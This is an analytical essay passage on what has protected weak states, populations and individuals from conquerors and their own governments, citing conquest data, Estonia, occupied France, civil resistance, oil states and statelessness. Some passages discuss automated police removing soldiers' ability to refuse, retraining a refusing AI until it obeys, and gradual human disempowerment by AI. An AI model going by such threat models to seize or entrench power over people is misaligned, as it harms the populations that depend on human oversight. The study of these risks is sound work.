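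*States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) widens the list further, to 482 states between 1816 and 2016. According to Our World in Data, it includes only states with at least 10,000 people, internal control over much of their territory, control over their foreign relations and recognition by other states. Aboriginal Australians had societies and land but no state of this kind, so their dispossession does not appear as a state death on any of these lists.

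States can still disappear without being counted. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-run territory inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, had its own government and army for about three decades. Azerbaijan defeated it in about a day in September 2023, and nearly all of its more than 100,000 Armenian inhabitants fled. Because other countries had never recognised it, its end does not appear in Correlates of War's *State System Membership (v2024)*, which runs to December 2024.

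Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, does include such places. He counts any state-like organisation that controls a populated territory, and finds no relationship between a state's strength and its risk of death. One chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, covers only the developing world. There, unrecognised states became less likely to die after 1945, but recognised ones did not. If a norm among recognised states were providing the protection, one would expect the opposite. However, Lemke's count of state deaths includes collapses from within, such as Somalia's in 1991, which a norm against conquest could not have prevented.

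Fazal and Lemke find that weakness poorly predicts whether a state will die, which is probably the best statistical support for the argument from weak states. But all the states they compare had territory, people and some means of defending themselves, so their findings are little evidence of how a party with none of these would fare.

### What came back in Estonia

States often recover from conquest. Fazal finds that about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned, and that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of return. On her figures, about one state in eight died violently and did not return. Some of the colonised states that her list leaves out, such as Cambodia and Fiji, also became independent again. Others did not, such as Herat, which lasted from 1829 to 1863 and is now a city in Afghanistan.

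Estonia lost its independence for 51 years. Almendron's *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine*, a reprint of an article by Fazal, lists it among the buffer states that died by conquest. Its government gave in to a Soviet ultimatum in June 1940 without a war, and the Soviet Union annexed the country in August.

Some of the old state survived abroad. Exiles maintained a government, though it governed nobody. The United States refused to recognise the annexation, and Estonia's consulate in New York stayed open throughout. According to Fazal, Franklin Roosevelt was even willing to delay an alliance with the Soviet Union because it demanded that he accept Soviet control of the Baltic states.

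More survived in Estonia itself, some of it because of the Soviet Union, which made Estonia a republic with its own borders, ministries and legislature, under Communist control. People went on speaking Estonian, and schools taught in it. In the late 1980s, when Moscow relaxed its control, Estonians gathered in huge crowds to sing patriotic songs, and the legislature began to assert its authority. It declared the restoration of independence on 20 August 1991, during a failed coup in Moscow.

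Many people who had lived in the old republic were not there to see it. Soviet authorities deported about 10,000 people in June 1941 and more than 20,000 in March 1949. Between the deportations, Germany occupied the country, and the Germans and local collaborators killed nearly all of the roughly 1,000 Jews who had not escaped. Tens of thousands of Estonians fled west in 1944. Armed resisters known as the Forest Brothers hid in the woods, but Soviet forces had largely defeated them by the mid-1950s. Konstantin Päts, the president in 1940, died in a Soviet psychiatric hospital in 1956.

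Estonians' share of the population also fell, from about 88 per cent in 1934 to about 62 per cent in 1989, largely because of wartime losses and migration from the rest of the Soviet Union. A thirty-year-old in 1940 who lived to see independence again would have been 81. The possibility of recovery therefore protects a nation, which can wait for its conqueror to weaken, but it did not help Päts, who died before Estonia regained independence.

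### Removing a leader and leaving the state

Since 1945, strong states have more often replaced foreign governments than annexed foreign land. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam did the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978, but neither annexed the country. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States did not change either country's borders.

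On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked targets in and around Caracas, seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. The operation took only a few hours and killed dozens of people. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, became acting president two days later. Venezuela kept its borders, ministries, army and seat at the United Nations.

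This was not a state death by Fazal's definition, because Venezuela did not formally give up control of its foreign policy. But it lost some independence in practice. President Donald Trump said that the United States would "run" the country, and his administration claimed control over Venezuelan oil sales. Because Venezuela still had a government to collect taxes and police the streets, the United States could make demands without paying for an occupation.

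Bull argued that a state's defence does not depend on any one person, and the succession in Caracas is a good example. But Maduro himself ended up in a New York jail, even though he had bodyguards, an army and, at least in the eyes of his supporters, the legal status of a head of state. His case is probably a better guide than Venezuela's to how safe weak individuals are.

### Whether conquest pays

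A defenceless country may still be safe from a calculating neighbour if holding it would cost more than the conqueror could extract from it. Many people have thought that modern economies are especially hard to exploit, because educated workers can refuse to cooperate and nationalism makes them willing to refuse.

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argues that this is wrong. He studied the German occupations of both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Ruthless occupiers could make industrial societies work for them. Development gave people more reason to collaborate and gave occupiers more ways to apply pressure, since people in cities depend on wages, rations and railways that an occupier can cut off.

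Liberman thought it conservative to count a conquered industrial country as worth half as much, economically, as a committed ally of the same size. If an ally would contribute 40 per cent of its output to a war, for example, a conquered country might provide 20 per cent. *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996) notes that his answer is firm but heavily qualified. It covers only what an invader can extract after winning, so it does not imply that the invasion was worth its cost. Conquest also paid badly when the occupier was unwilling to be ruthless, the country was too poor or strategic aims came before profit.

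The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that occupied France paid Germany 479 billion francs between 1940 and 1944, and that the payments in 1943 equalled 55.5 per cent of French output. Germany took billions more in loot. The output figure leaves out much of the black market, so the true share was probably somewhat lower.

The British historian Alan Milward estimated that, over the whole war, Germany's revenue from occupied countries equalled 40 per cent of its domestic tax revenue. France supplied 42 per cent of this occupation revenue, equivalent to about 17 per cent of Germany's domestic tax revenue. The economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White calculated in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* that the payments required the French to cut consumption by the equivalent of 16 per cent a year for twenty years, not counting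 the workers whom Germany conscripted.

These figures are evidence against relying on usefulness for protection. A skilled population is safer if an invader would lose its skills, as might happen at a chip factory whose engineers can leave. French factory workers mostly stayed, because their families and ration cards were in France, so their usefulness made conquest more profitable.

The political scientist David Edelstein reached a gloomier conclusion about occupation in *Occupational Hazards* (2008), but he judged occupations by whether they achieved lasting political goals, such as leaving behind a stable and friendly government. Such goals usually take years to achieve, and the longer an occupation lasts, the more the population resents it and the more voters at home want it to end. Edelstein found that occupations do better when the population thinks it needs help, when both sides fear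 the same outside enemy and when the occupier can credibly promise to leave. West Germany and Japan after 1945 met these conditions fairly well, but Iraq after 2003 did not.

Liberman and Edelstein can therefore both be right. An occupier can get coal and aircraft parts for four years from people who hate it, but will find it much harder to get them to vote for a friendly government after the troops leave.

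### Why the French did not all resist

A strong national identity does not always make a conquered country hard to hold. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, 2018) uses France to show this. The French were strongly nationalist in 1940, but domestic political rivalries and the international situation kept their nationalism from turning into general resistance. Nationalism can also lead people to put up with an occupier or help it.

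The leaders of the collaborating Vichy government thought of themselves as patriots. In 1941, they expected Britain to surrender soon, and they hoped to secure a better place for France in a Europe that Hitler would control. Their government volunteered far more money and manpower than the armistice required. Many Vichy leaders also saw the French left as a worse enemy than Germany, and defeat gave them a chance to govern without it.

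Collaboration saved Germany a lot of manpower. In the summer of 1942, Germany had about 3,000 police in the occupied zone, while the French police numbered about 100,000. That July, French police arrested some 13,000 Jews in and around Paris, over 4,000 of them children, and handed them over for deportation. Nearly all of them died. The French administration survived the occupation largely intact, and its survival made the arrests easier.

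France is only one case, and an unusually favourable one for the occupier. Germany offered Polish leaders no comparable role and treated Poles much more brutally, and Poland developed one of the largest underground armies in Europe. French resistance also grew after Germany began to lose the war and Vichy began conscripting young men to work in German factories. People seem to resist more when they expect the occupier to lose and when obedience no longer keeps them safe. People might collaborate with an AI that looked certain to win, but an AI with no use for human work would have little to offer them.

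### How many people it takes to hold a country

Military planners have long used a rule of thumb of 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. The United States Army's counterinsurgency manual of 2006 described this as a common minimum, counting local police and soldiers as well as foreign troops. For a country of ten million people, it gives

10,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 200,000

If the occupier provides all 200,000 soldiers and each serves there one year in three, it needs 600,000 altogether, and few countries have an army that large.

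The rule is rough. In 2011 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 campaigns and found no ratio at which success became reliable. But the rule still helps to show why poor countries have often been less profitable to hold than rich ones. Suppose each of the 200,000 costs $100,000 a year, or $20 billion in total, and the occupier can extract a fifth of the country's output.

| Output per person | Total output | Extracted each year | Gain after paying 200,000 people |
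|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $300 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| $2,000 | $20 billion | $4 billion | −$16 billion |

If automation cut the cost from $20 billion to $3 billion, even the poor country would yield a $1 billion profit. Whether it could depends on how many of the 200,000 people could be replaced by machines.

How far machines could shrink an occupying force depends on what its members do. Suppose a force of 200,000 occupies a country of 10 million, with 60,000 people monitoring the population and analysing information, 60,000 guarding buildings, roads and prisons, and 80,000 patrolling and making arrests. If machines did nine tenths of the monitoring and half of the guarding, the occupier would still need 6,000 + 30,000 + 80,000 = 116,000 people, or 11.6 per 1,000 inhabitants. If they did all of the monitoring and the other jobs stayed the same, it would need 140,000.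 Perfect surveillance would probably reduce the other jobs too, because an occupier who knows where every organiser sleeps can send one team to the right door instead of patrolling the whole district. But the occupier could get down to 20,000 people only if machines did most of the physical work as well.

Surveillance technology is further along than technology for physical control. In August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's servers. The same month, Israel called up about 60,000 reservists as it prepared to take Gaza City. Under the planning rule, Gaza's roughly 2.1 million people would require 42,000 security personnel. The comparison is loose because Israel was fighting an armed enemy as well as controlling civilians, but extensive surveillance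 clearly did not remove its need for soldiers. The intelligence unit also depended on Microsoft, which cut off its access to some services in September.

Machines have begun to do some of the physical work. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. People still operated the machines remotely, and guarding a city for years involves many jobs that are harder to automate than an assault on a trench. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the American military use them in fully autonomous weapons, saying current AI was not reliable enough. Models have improved considerably since then, and an occupier willing to shoot the wrong people could accept a less reliable system.

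Resisters can buy machines too. In August 2025, an armed group in Colombia used a drone to attack a police helicopter, and at least a dozen officers died. Cheap drones might therefore raise the number of guards an occupier needs, though an occupier with good enough surveillance could probably control who buys parts and detect anyone who assembles them.

The planning rule also assumes that the conqueror wants the inhabitants to stay. At 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, holding Nagorno-Karabakh and its population of about 100,000 would have taken 2,000. After nearly everyone fled, Azerbaijan had almost no one left to police. Fazal warns that states seeking to annex territory often attack civilians indiscriminately to subdue an area or even to empty it. A conqueror that needs workers has a reason to avoid such attacks, which a conqueror that wants only land for its machines would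 lack.

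## What protects people from their own governments

A foreign conqueror has to fight its way into a country before it can find out who lives where, but a government is already there. Its police know the language and the streets, its tax office has records of where people work, and its citizens have no army to keep it out. Finland's soldiers inflicted heavy losses on the Soviet forces that took Finnish land, but one person can do little harm to the police who come to their door.

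A government can also control its own population more easily than an occupier could. Countries in the European Union have on average about 3.4 police officers per 1,000 inhabitants, roughly a sixth of what military planners recommend for an occupation. So few are enough because most people obey most laws without being watched, and burglary victims call the police themselves. The inhabitants also pay for this policing through their taxes.

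Most governments nevertheless kill very few of their citizens, so something other than these two costs must usually restrain them.

### How many people governments kill

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts deaths in several kinds of organised violence, including the deliberate killing of civilians, which it calls one-sided violence. *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines this as the use of armed force against civilians by a government or a formally organised group that causes at least 25 deaths in a year.

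One-sided violence killed about 1.3 million people between 1989 and 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024, updated October 2026). Wars between states killed about 510,000, including soldiers. Rwanda accounts for about 800,000 of the deaths from one-sided violence, nearly all of them in the 1994 genocide, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine accounts for roughly 370,000 of the deaths in wars between states. Without those two events, one-sided violence would still have killed far more people, about 500,000 compared with 140,000.

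One-sided violence also includes killings by rebels and militias, and killings of foreigners, so many of these victims were not killed by their own government. In 2025, the program recorded around 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence, the most since 1994. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) attributes this mainly to massacres by a paramilitary alliance after it captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) puts the number killed by governments at almost 5,900. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year, about sixteen times as many.

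But the count misses much of the killing that a government in firm control is likely to do. It leaves out killings in custody, deaths from hunger and disease, and killings by any government that killed fewer than 25 civilians in the year. Closed countries are also hard to observe. UCDP's *Government of China* includes the attack on demonstrators in Beijing on 4 June 1989, but notes that reports from Xinjiang and Tibet have often been impossible to verify. Even an official figure may be too low. Reuters' *Tanzania inquiry says over 500 killed in last year's election violence* (2026) reported that a commission appointed by Tanzania's government found that at least 518 people died in violence around the October 2025 election. According to Human Rights Watch's *Missed Opportunity on Tanzania Election Violence* (2026), the commission's chair said the figure might be incomplete, and the government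 has not published the full report.

The Uppsala figures for one-sided violence also start in 1989, so they leave out the killings under Hitler, Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge. The best-known estimate for the whole twentieth century comes from the American political scientist Rudolph Rummel, who counted all intentional killing of unarmed people by governments, which he called "democide". His first total was about 170 million. He raised it to 262 million in *20th Century Democide* (University of Hawaii), adding 38 million for the Chinese famine of 1958–62 and 50 million for colonial rule. He calculated that this was six times the number of people who died in combat in all the century's wars, including civil wars.

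Barbara Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, objected that Rummel almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses and that his definition was extremely broad. For Cambodia, she had used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million deaths but lowered them to 1.2 or 1.3 million because of a CIA demographic study. Rummel's figure, which covered a longer period, was almost 3.2 million. But Harff defended him against critics who wanted precision, since few killers keep accurate counts. His broad conclusion would hold even if the true total were only a third of his revised one, because that would be 87 million, about twice the 44 million combat deaths that his ratio implies.

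Rummel blamed concentrated power for mass killing by governments. Harff replies that power permits such killing but does not explain it. Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds, while Sri Lanka's elected government killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected rebels and supporters in 1989–90.

A stronger army can make civilians safer or less safe. Soldiers in weak armies may loot because they have no supplies, take revenge because nobody controls them, and shoot at random because they cannot tell who the rebels are. A strong army has fewer of these problems but can carry out a massacre more efficiently. Chae (2025), in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, compared 60 governments fighting 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011. Military strength was associated with less killing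 of civilians in democracies, but with more in autocracies and where the victims belonged to an ethnic group excluded from politics. Machines that never loot or take revenge might therefore make people safer under a government that has to answer to the people it rules, and less safe under one that does not.

### Why soldiers refuse

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested whether unarmed people can hold a government to account. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede, and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the count to 2019 and found almost the same gap, 51 per cent to 26. A campaign counted as successful if it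 achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

The gap does not prove that giving up weapons doubles a movement's chances. The data include only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so they leave out movements that the police broke up early. Violent and nonviolent campaigns may also face different kinds of government. According to the Peace Science Digest, governments carried out mass killings during 68 per cent of violent campaigns and 23 per cent of nonviolent ones between 1955 and 2013. Armed revolt may have provoked some of those killings, but people may also have taken up arms because their government was already murderous.

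Chenoweth argues that movements succeed because every ruler depends on soldiers, police, civil servants, business owners and state media. A movement wins by getting enough of them to stop cooperating.

1. The movement grows until it includes people from many parts of society, among them relatives and neighbours of the police.
2. The ruler orders the police or army to use force. An officer who refuses alone risks prison or worse, so most officers wait to see what others will do.
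3. Some officers quietly fail to act, or the killing of unarmed people brings even more people onto the streets.
4. Others see that the order is failing. Refusing now looks safer, because the ruler cannot punish everyone, and obeying looks riskier, because the next government might put them on trial.
5. Officials and business owners reach the same conclusion, and the ruler gives up or flees.

In Serbia in 2000, police were ordered to fire on demonstrators protesting against Slobodan Milošević's attempt to steal an election. Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, recounts that the police pretended not to hear the order. Activists with stolen walkie-talkies heard it, saw that nobody was obeying, and realised they had won.

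Military defection does not always put civilians in charge. According to DW's *Madagascar* (2025), the country's president, Andry Rajoelina, reportedly fled in October 2025 after an elite army unit joined protests against him and called on security forces to "refuse orders to shoot". The United Nations had counted at least 22 deaths by the time of that call. The day after it, AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025) reported that the unit had claimed command of all the country's armed forces. The unit's colonel became president within a week.

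Soldiers who refuse orders can't protect people from their government if too few others join them. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused an order to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. Other commanders carried out the order, and a court sent him to prison for five years. In Bahrain in 2011, crowds that were huge for such a small country demanded reform from a Sunni monarchy that ruled a Shia majority. The security forces included many Sunnis recruited from Pakistan, Jordan and elsewhere, who had no relatives in the crowd. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more forces, and the monarchy survived.

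Failure has become more common. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time between 2010 and 2019. The success rate for violent campaigns fell to 8 per cent. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center looks at a narrower set, mass movements demanding democracy, and reports that about 90 per cent of them have failed since 2010.

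In 2020, Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in nonviolent movements for their failing more often. Average participation at a campaign's peak had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Movements also relied too much on demonstrations organised quickly through social media, and more of them had violent fringes. By 2025, Chenoweth put more weight on governments, which had learned from one another how to defeat movements. The later explanation fits the data better, because changes in nonviolent movements cannot explain why armed ones are failing more often too.

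Many of the governments' new methods aim to prevent defection. Governments teach recruits that protesters work for foreign enemies, pay off the ruler's inner circle, purge officers they suspect, and split the security forces so that one unit's mutiny does not spread. When the security forces stay loyal, a government can kill many people. After the protests in Iran that began in December 2025, one human rights news agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January, and other estimates ranged from 12,000 to 20,000, according to *Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*. The authorities were still making mass arrests.

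### When machines take the orders

Rulers spend so much effort on their soldiers' loyalty because soldiers can refuse. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 police officers in the capital and needs 800 to clear the main square. If more than 200 refuse, the operation fails. Now suppose machines do a share *a* of the police work, and the ruler keeps only enough officers for the rest. The share of the remaining officers who must refuse to stop the operation is more than

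0.2 / (1 − a)

| Share of police work done by machines | Officers left | Share of them who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | more than 20 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 500 | more than 40 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 300 | more than 67 per cent |
| 80 per cent or more | 200 or fewer | refusal cannot stop it |

The ruler therefore does not need to automate the whole police force to be safe from mutiny. The remaining officers are also likely to be more loyal than average, since the ruler chooses whom to keep. An officer who knows that two thirds of his colleagues would have to join him has less reason to mutiny first.

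Machines still need people to build, repair and direct them, and those people can refuse too. A foreign supplier can also refuse, as Microsoft did when it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. But engineers in a distant office do not see the crowd or recognise relatives in it. A ruler can also pay and watch two hundred engineers more easily than ten thousand police officers.

Police robots might refuse to attack unarmed demonstrators. A developer could train an AI system never to help with such attacks, and if every robot ran on that system, they would all refuse together. But a ruler could test the system on simulated protests beforehand and retrain it until it obeyed. Milošević had no such way of finding out what his police would do. An AI that refuses therefore protects people only if the ruler cannot alter or replace it.

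None of this has happened on a large scale yet. In the 2025 talk, Chenoweth said governments were using AI mainly for propaganda, selective repression and dividing their opponents, and did not list preventing defection among its main uses. Movements can use AI as well. One group in Russia used an algorithm to search video from polling stations in 2018 and found hundreds of cases of ballot stuffing. In *AI for Democracy Movements* (2026), Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian report that activists and researchers at a Harvard workshop saw real promise in such tools but thought nothing could replace personal relationships.

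AI also cannot replace the threat to stop working. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. The government closed all but three crossings because the city could not run its hospitals without the workers.

### Rulers who live on oil

Governments funded by oil are the closest existing case of rulers who do not need their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that states more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force, and that people in oil states may not move into the jobs and education that usually make them harder to rule. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported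 that oil states were 50 per cent more likely than others to be autocracies.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparing different countries at one time can mislead. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil. When they followed the same countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, they found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries more autocratic.

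Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil's harmful effect appears after the 1970s, even with methods like those of Haber and Menaldo. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil, but governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. The most plausible reading of the dispute is that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power more than it turns democracies into autocracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

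Some rich oil states also treat citizens better than foreign workers. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens free schooling, health care, and often housing and government jobs. But citizens are only about a tenth of the residents. Foreigners do nearly all the work in private companies, and for decades employers could stop many of them from changing jobs or leaving the country. Many worked in dangerous heat for low wages, and some went months without pay. Qatar removed most of the restrictions on changing jobs and leaving the country by 2020, after years of criticism over its role as host of the football World Cup.

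So these countries have given fewer rights to migrant workers, whose labour they need most, than to citizens, whose labour they need least. The government can deport a Nepali builder who strikes, and his employer can replace him with another. Mohseni's model predicts this, because in it competing suppliers end up with no more than their fallback. Citizens do well partly because there are few of them. Oil revenue of $40 billion a year is $100,000 each for 400,000 citizens but $1,000 each for 40 million.

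However, generosity to citizens does not show that rulers will look after people they do not need at all. Gulf rulers still rely on citizens to staff the ministries and much of the police and army, and many leading families are related. The benefits also depend on citizenship, which the ruler can take away. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, the ruling family has become very rich from oil since the 1990s while most people have remained poor.

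### From oil revenue to AI revenue

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) extend the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. Governments and companies invest in people's education and health partly because they profit from people's work. If AI does that work, they will have less reason to invest, just as a ruler with oil wells has less reason to build schools. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to automate more and more senior jobs. They recommend building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, spreading control of AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their leverage.

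Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without a coup and without any AI system seeking power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human workers, officials and soldiers. That need shrinks as AI replaces people. Changes in one system also affect the others. For example, rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions. If wages collapsed and most revenue came from AI companies instead, a government would have more reason to listen to those companies, which could then lobby for laws that let them replace workers faster.

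Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that people must be useful to be treated decently. They rarely work or fight, yet democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Citizens could likewise vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds after their jobs had disappeared. But an election protects them only if the loser leaves office, and he may leave because soldiers and officials would not support him if he stayed. If he could rely on machines instead, citizens would lose that protection as well as their jobs.

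People might also notice the danger and stop it, perhaps with advice from AI systems that worked for them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition makes this hard. A country that kept people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply might fall behind its rivals, so each country has a reason to automate even if most of its citizens would prefer that no country did. But this pressure does not apply equally to everything. A country can compete without automated police at its own demonstrations, even if it needs automated factories.

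The example of oil states probably understates how much full automation would weaken people's protection from their governments. A ruler with oil revenue can do without most people's taxes, but he still needs people to guard the wells and arrest his opponents. However, oil states mostly began with weak institutions, while many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are established democracies, as Norway was when it found oil.

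### Leaving and hiding

People who cannot restrain their government may try to get away from it. James C. Scott, an American political scientist and anthropologist, argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia descend from people who fled lowland kingdoms to escape taxes, conscription and slavery. The mountains were slow and expensive for soldiers to cross. The people there moved often and grew roots such as cassava, which can stay in the ground until a family needs them. Tax collectors therefore could not seize the harvest as easily as they could seize rice.

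The historian Victor Lieberman doubts that flight from the state explains as much of hill society as Scott claims. Scott thought his account stopped applying after about 1950, when roads, telephones and helicopters let governments reach the hills. To escape this way, people need land that officials cannot easily reach and where they can grow food, and drones and satellites leave very little land out of reach.

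Those who stay can resist quietly if their employer depends on them and cannot watch them all the time. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), Scott described two years in a Malaysian rice village where poor people worked slowly, stole grain and spread gossip about the rich, but never openly rebelled. His study also shows what happened to such resistance when machines arrived. In 1975, workers harvested virtually all the region's rice by hand, but by 1980 combine harvesters brought in about 80 per cent of it. Women who planted the seedlings, a job the machines could not do, tried to boycott farmers who had hired the machines. The farmers threatened to bring in planters from elsewhere, and the women gave in.

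East Germany shows how much people's ability to leave depends on the border. Between 1949 and August 1961, about 2.7 million people left for the West, from an initial population of about 19 million. Many were young and skilled. The government was losing the doctors and engineers it had trained, so it built the Berlin Wall. From then until the end of 1988, only about 600,000 people left, and average departures fell from about 225,000 a year to about 22,000. Most of those who left had official permission, and many of these were pensioners whose work the state no longer needed. About 40,000 people escaped directly across the fortified border, and at least 140 died at the Berlin Wall.

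Exit became powerful again in 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria and East Germans began leaving that way. The economist Albert Hirschman observed that discontented people usually either leave or protest, but that departures and protests now strengthened each other. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Thousands of police and soldiers were waiting, but local leaders did not order them to attack. The Stasi, the secret police, knew a great deal about the opposition, with about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and a vast network of informers. The government fell because its leaders and enforcers would not use enough violence to save it, and the Soviet Union would not use force on their behalf.

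The East Germans had two advantages that most people lack. West Germany treated them as its own citizens and let them in, and their own government needed them. Emigration hurts a ruler much less when he has a source of income other than his people's work. Nearly eight million people, roughly a quarter of the population, left Venezuela after about 2014, but Nicolás Maduro remained in power until American forces seized him. A ruler with automated factories might be glad to see his opponents go. In Thompson's model, too, people who flee gain leverage only because someone wants what they produce.

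### One person and an organised population

A lone person has very few of these protections. One person's refusal to work does not stop a government, and General Xu's rank did not keep him out of prison. Hiding also requires other people. About 7,000 Jews went into hiding in Berlin during the Second World War, and only about 1,700 survived, usually because several non-Jewish helpers had given them food, papers or a place to sleep. Facial recognition cameras and traceable payments would make such help harder to give. A person who can still cross a border may be safe, but only if another state lets them in. A lone person is therefore usually safest when the government has no reason to notice them.

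Organised populations have done far better. They have brought down governments that could have killed any of their members, including some with huge secret police forces. But they have mostly relied on people the ruler needed, above all soldiers and police, and their success rate has fallen even though machines have not yet replaced those people. Populations are therefore in the strongest position before automation, when they can still demand limits on who may command armed machines. The English Parliament imposed a similar limit after 1689 by legalising the discipline of a standing army for only about a year at a time, so the king had to keep asking Parliament to renew it.

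## Legal status as protection for states, persons and AI systems

Parliament's yearly law restrained the king because he needed it to discipline his army lawfully. Weak states also depend on law, through legal recognition by other governments, and some have survived because of it while barely controlling their territory.

### States that could not control their territory

*Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982) asked how some of the world's weakest states had lasted. Between 1958 and the summer of 1981, sub-Saharan Africa had more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries. In 1981, the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda lacked a monopoly of force in their own countries, which was the sociologist Max Weber's test of whether a state exists. Yet since independence, no country in the region had broken up or lost land to a neighbour against its government's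 wishes.

Jackson and Rosberg distinguish empirical statehood, which is actual control over a territory and its people, from juridical statehood, which is the legal status a country gets when other states recognise it as sovereign. They argue that juridical statehood explains the survival of the weak states they study better than control does.

Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, illustrates how legal status can help a weak state survive. By one estimate, its governing elite misappropriated as much as 60 per cent of the annual budget. In 1977 and 1978, rebels based in Angola invaded the copper-rich province of Shaba, and the army could not stop them. President Mobutu called on Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States, and with their help he kept the province and stayed in power. As the head of a recognised government, he could lawfully invite foreign troops, which the rebels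 could not do however much of Shaba they held. But copper and the Cold War gave his allies other reasons to come, so Zaire's usefulness and the balance between outside powers also helped it survive.

Lesotho and Transkei make a cleaner comparison. South Africa surrounds Lesotho and could easily have overrun it. Transkei was one of the "homelands" that South Africa's white government created for black people, and Jackson and Rosberg thought it was as much a state in practice as some other African territories. Other countries recognised Lesotho when it became independent from Britain, but only South Africa recognised Transkei. Jackson and Rosberg expected Transkei to last only as long as apartheid, and South Africa reabsorbed it in 1994. Lesotho still exists, although recognition did not keep its people or its government safe. South African commandos killed 42 people in its capital in December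 1982, and a South African blockade helped bring down its prime minister in 1986.

Other African governments upheld the old colonial borders partly because they saw those borders as the framework in which Africans had won their freedom, and partly because they feared claims on their own territory. Most ruled over groups that might want to secede or join a neighbour, so a successful claim against one country would have encouraged claims against the rest. Outside powers mostly supported the existing borders too. When Somalia seized Ethiopian land in 1977, the Soviet Union switched its support from Somalia to Ethiopia. Ethiopia drove the Somalis out with Soviet and Cuban help but did not then invade Somalia.

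Recognition probably doesn't fully explain why weak states survive. Conquest became rarer everywhere after 1945, and Lemke found that unrecognised states in the developing world became safer too.

The same rules did little to protect the people inside the borders. At the founding meeting of the Organisation of African Unity in 1963, Kenya's delegation said that Somalis who did not want to live in Kenya were "perfectly free to leave us and our territory", but leaving only helps people whom another country will accept.

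### People whom no country claims

Between the world wars, millions of Europeans were stateless. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that they had lost the status on which all their other rights depended. She was writing partly from experience, having been stateless herself from 1937 to 1951, according to the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Rights*.

The French and American revolutions proclaimed rights that belonged to every human being, whatever their government. Arendt observed that in practice governments enforced these rights for their own citizens, and nobody enforced them for stateless people. They lost their homes and could not find new ones, because no country would let them settle. They also lost their legal standing in every country, because treaties between governments determine how each country treats the other's citizens. During the Second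 World War, stateless people were worse off than enemy aliens, whose governments could still protect them indirectly through international agreements. Arendt concluded that there is a "right to have rights", meaning a right to belong to a community that judges people by what they do and say.

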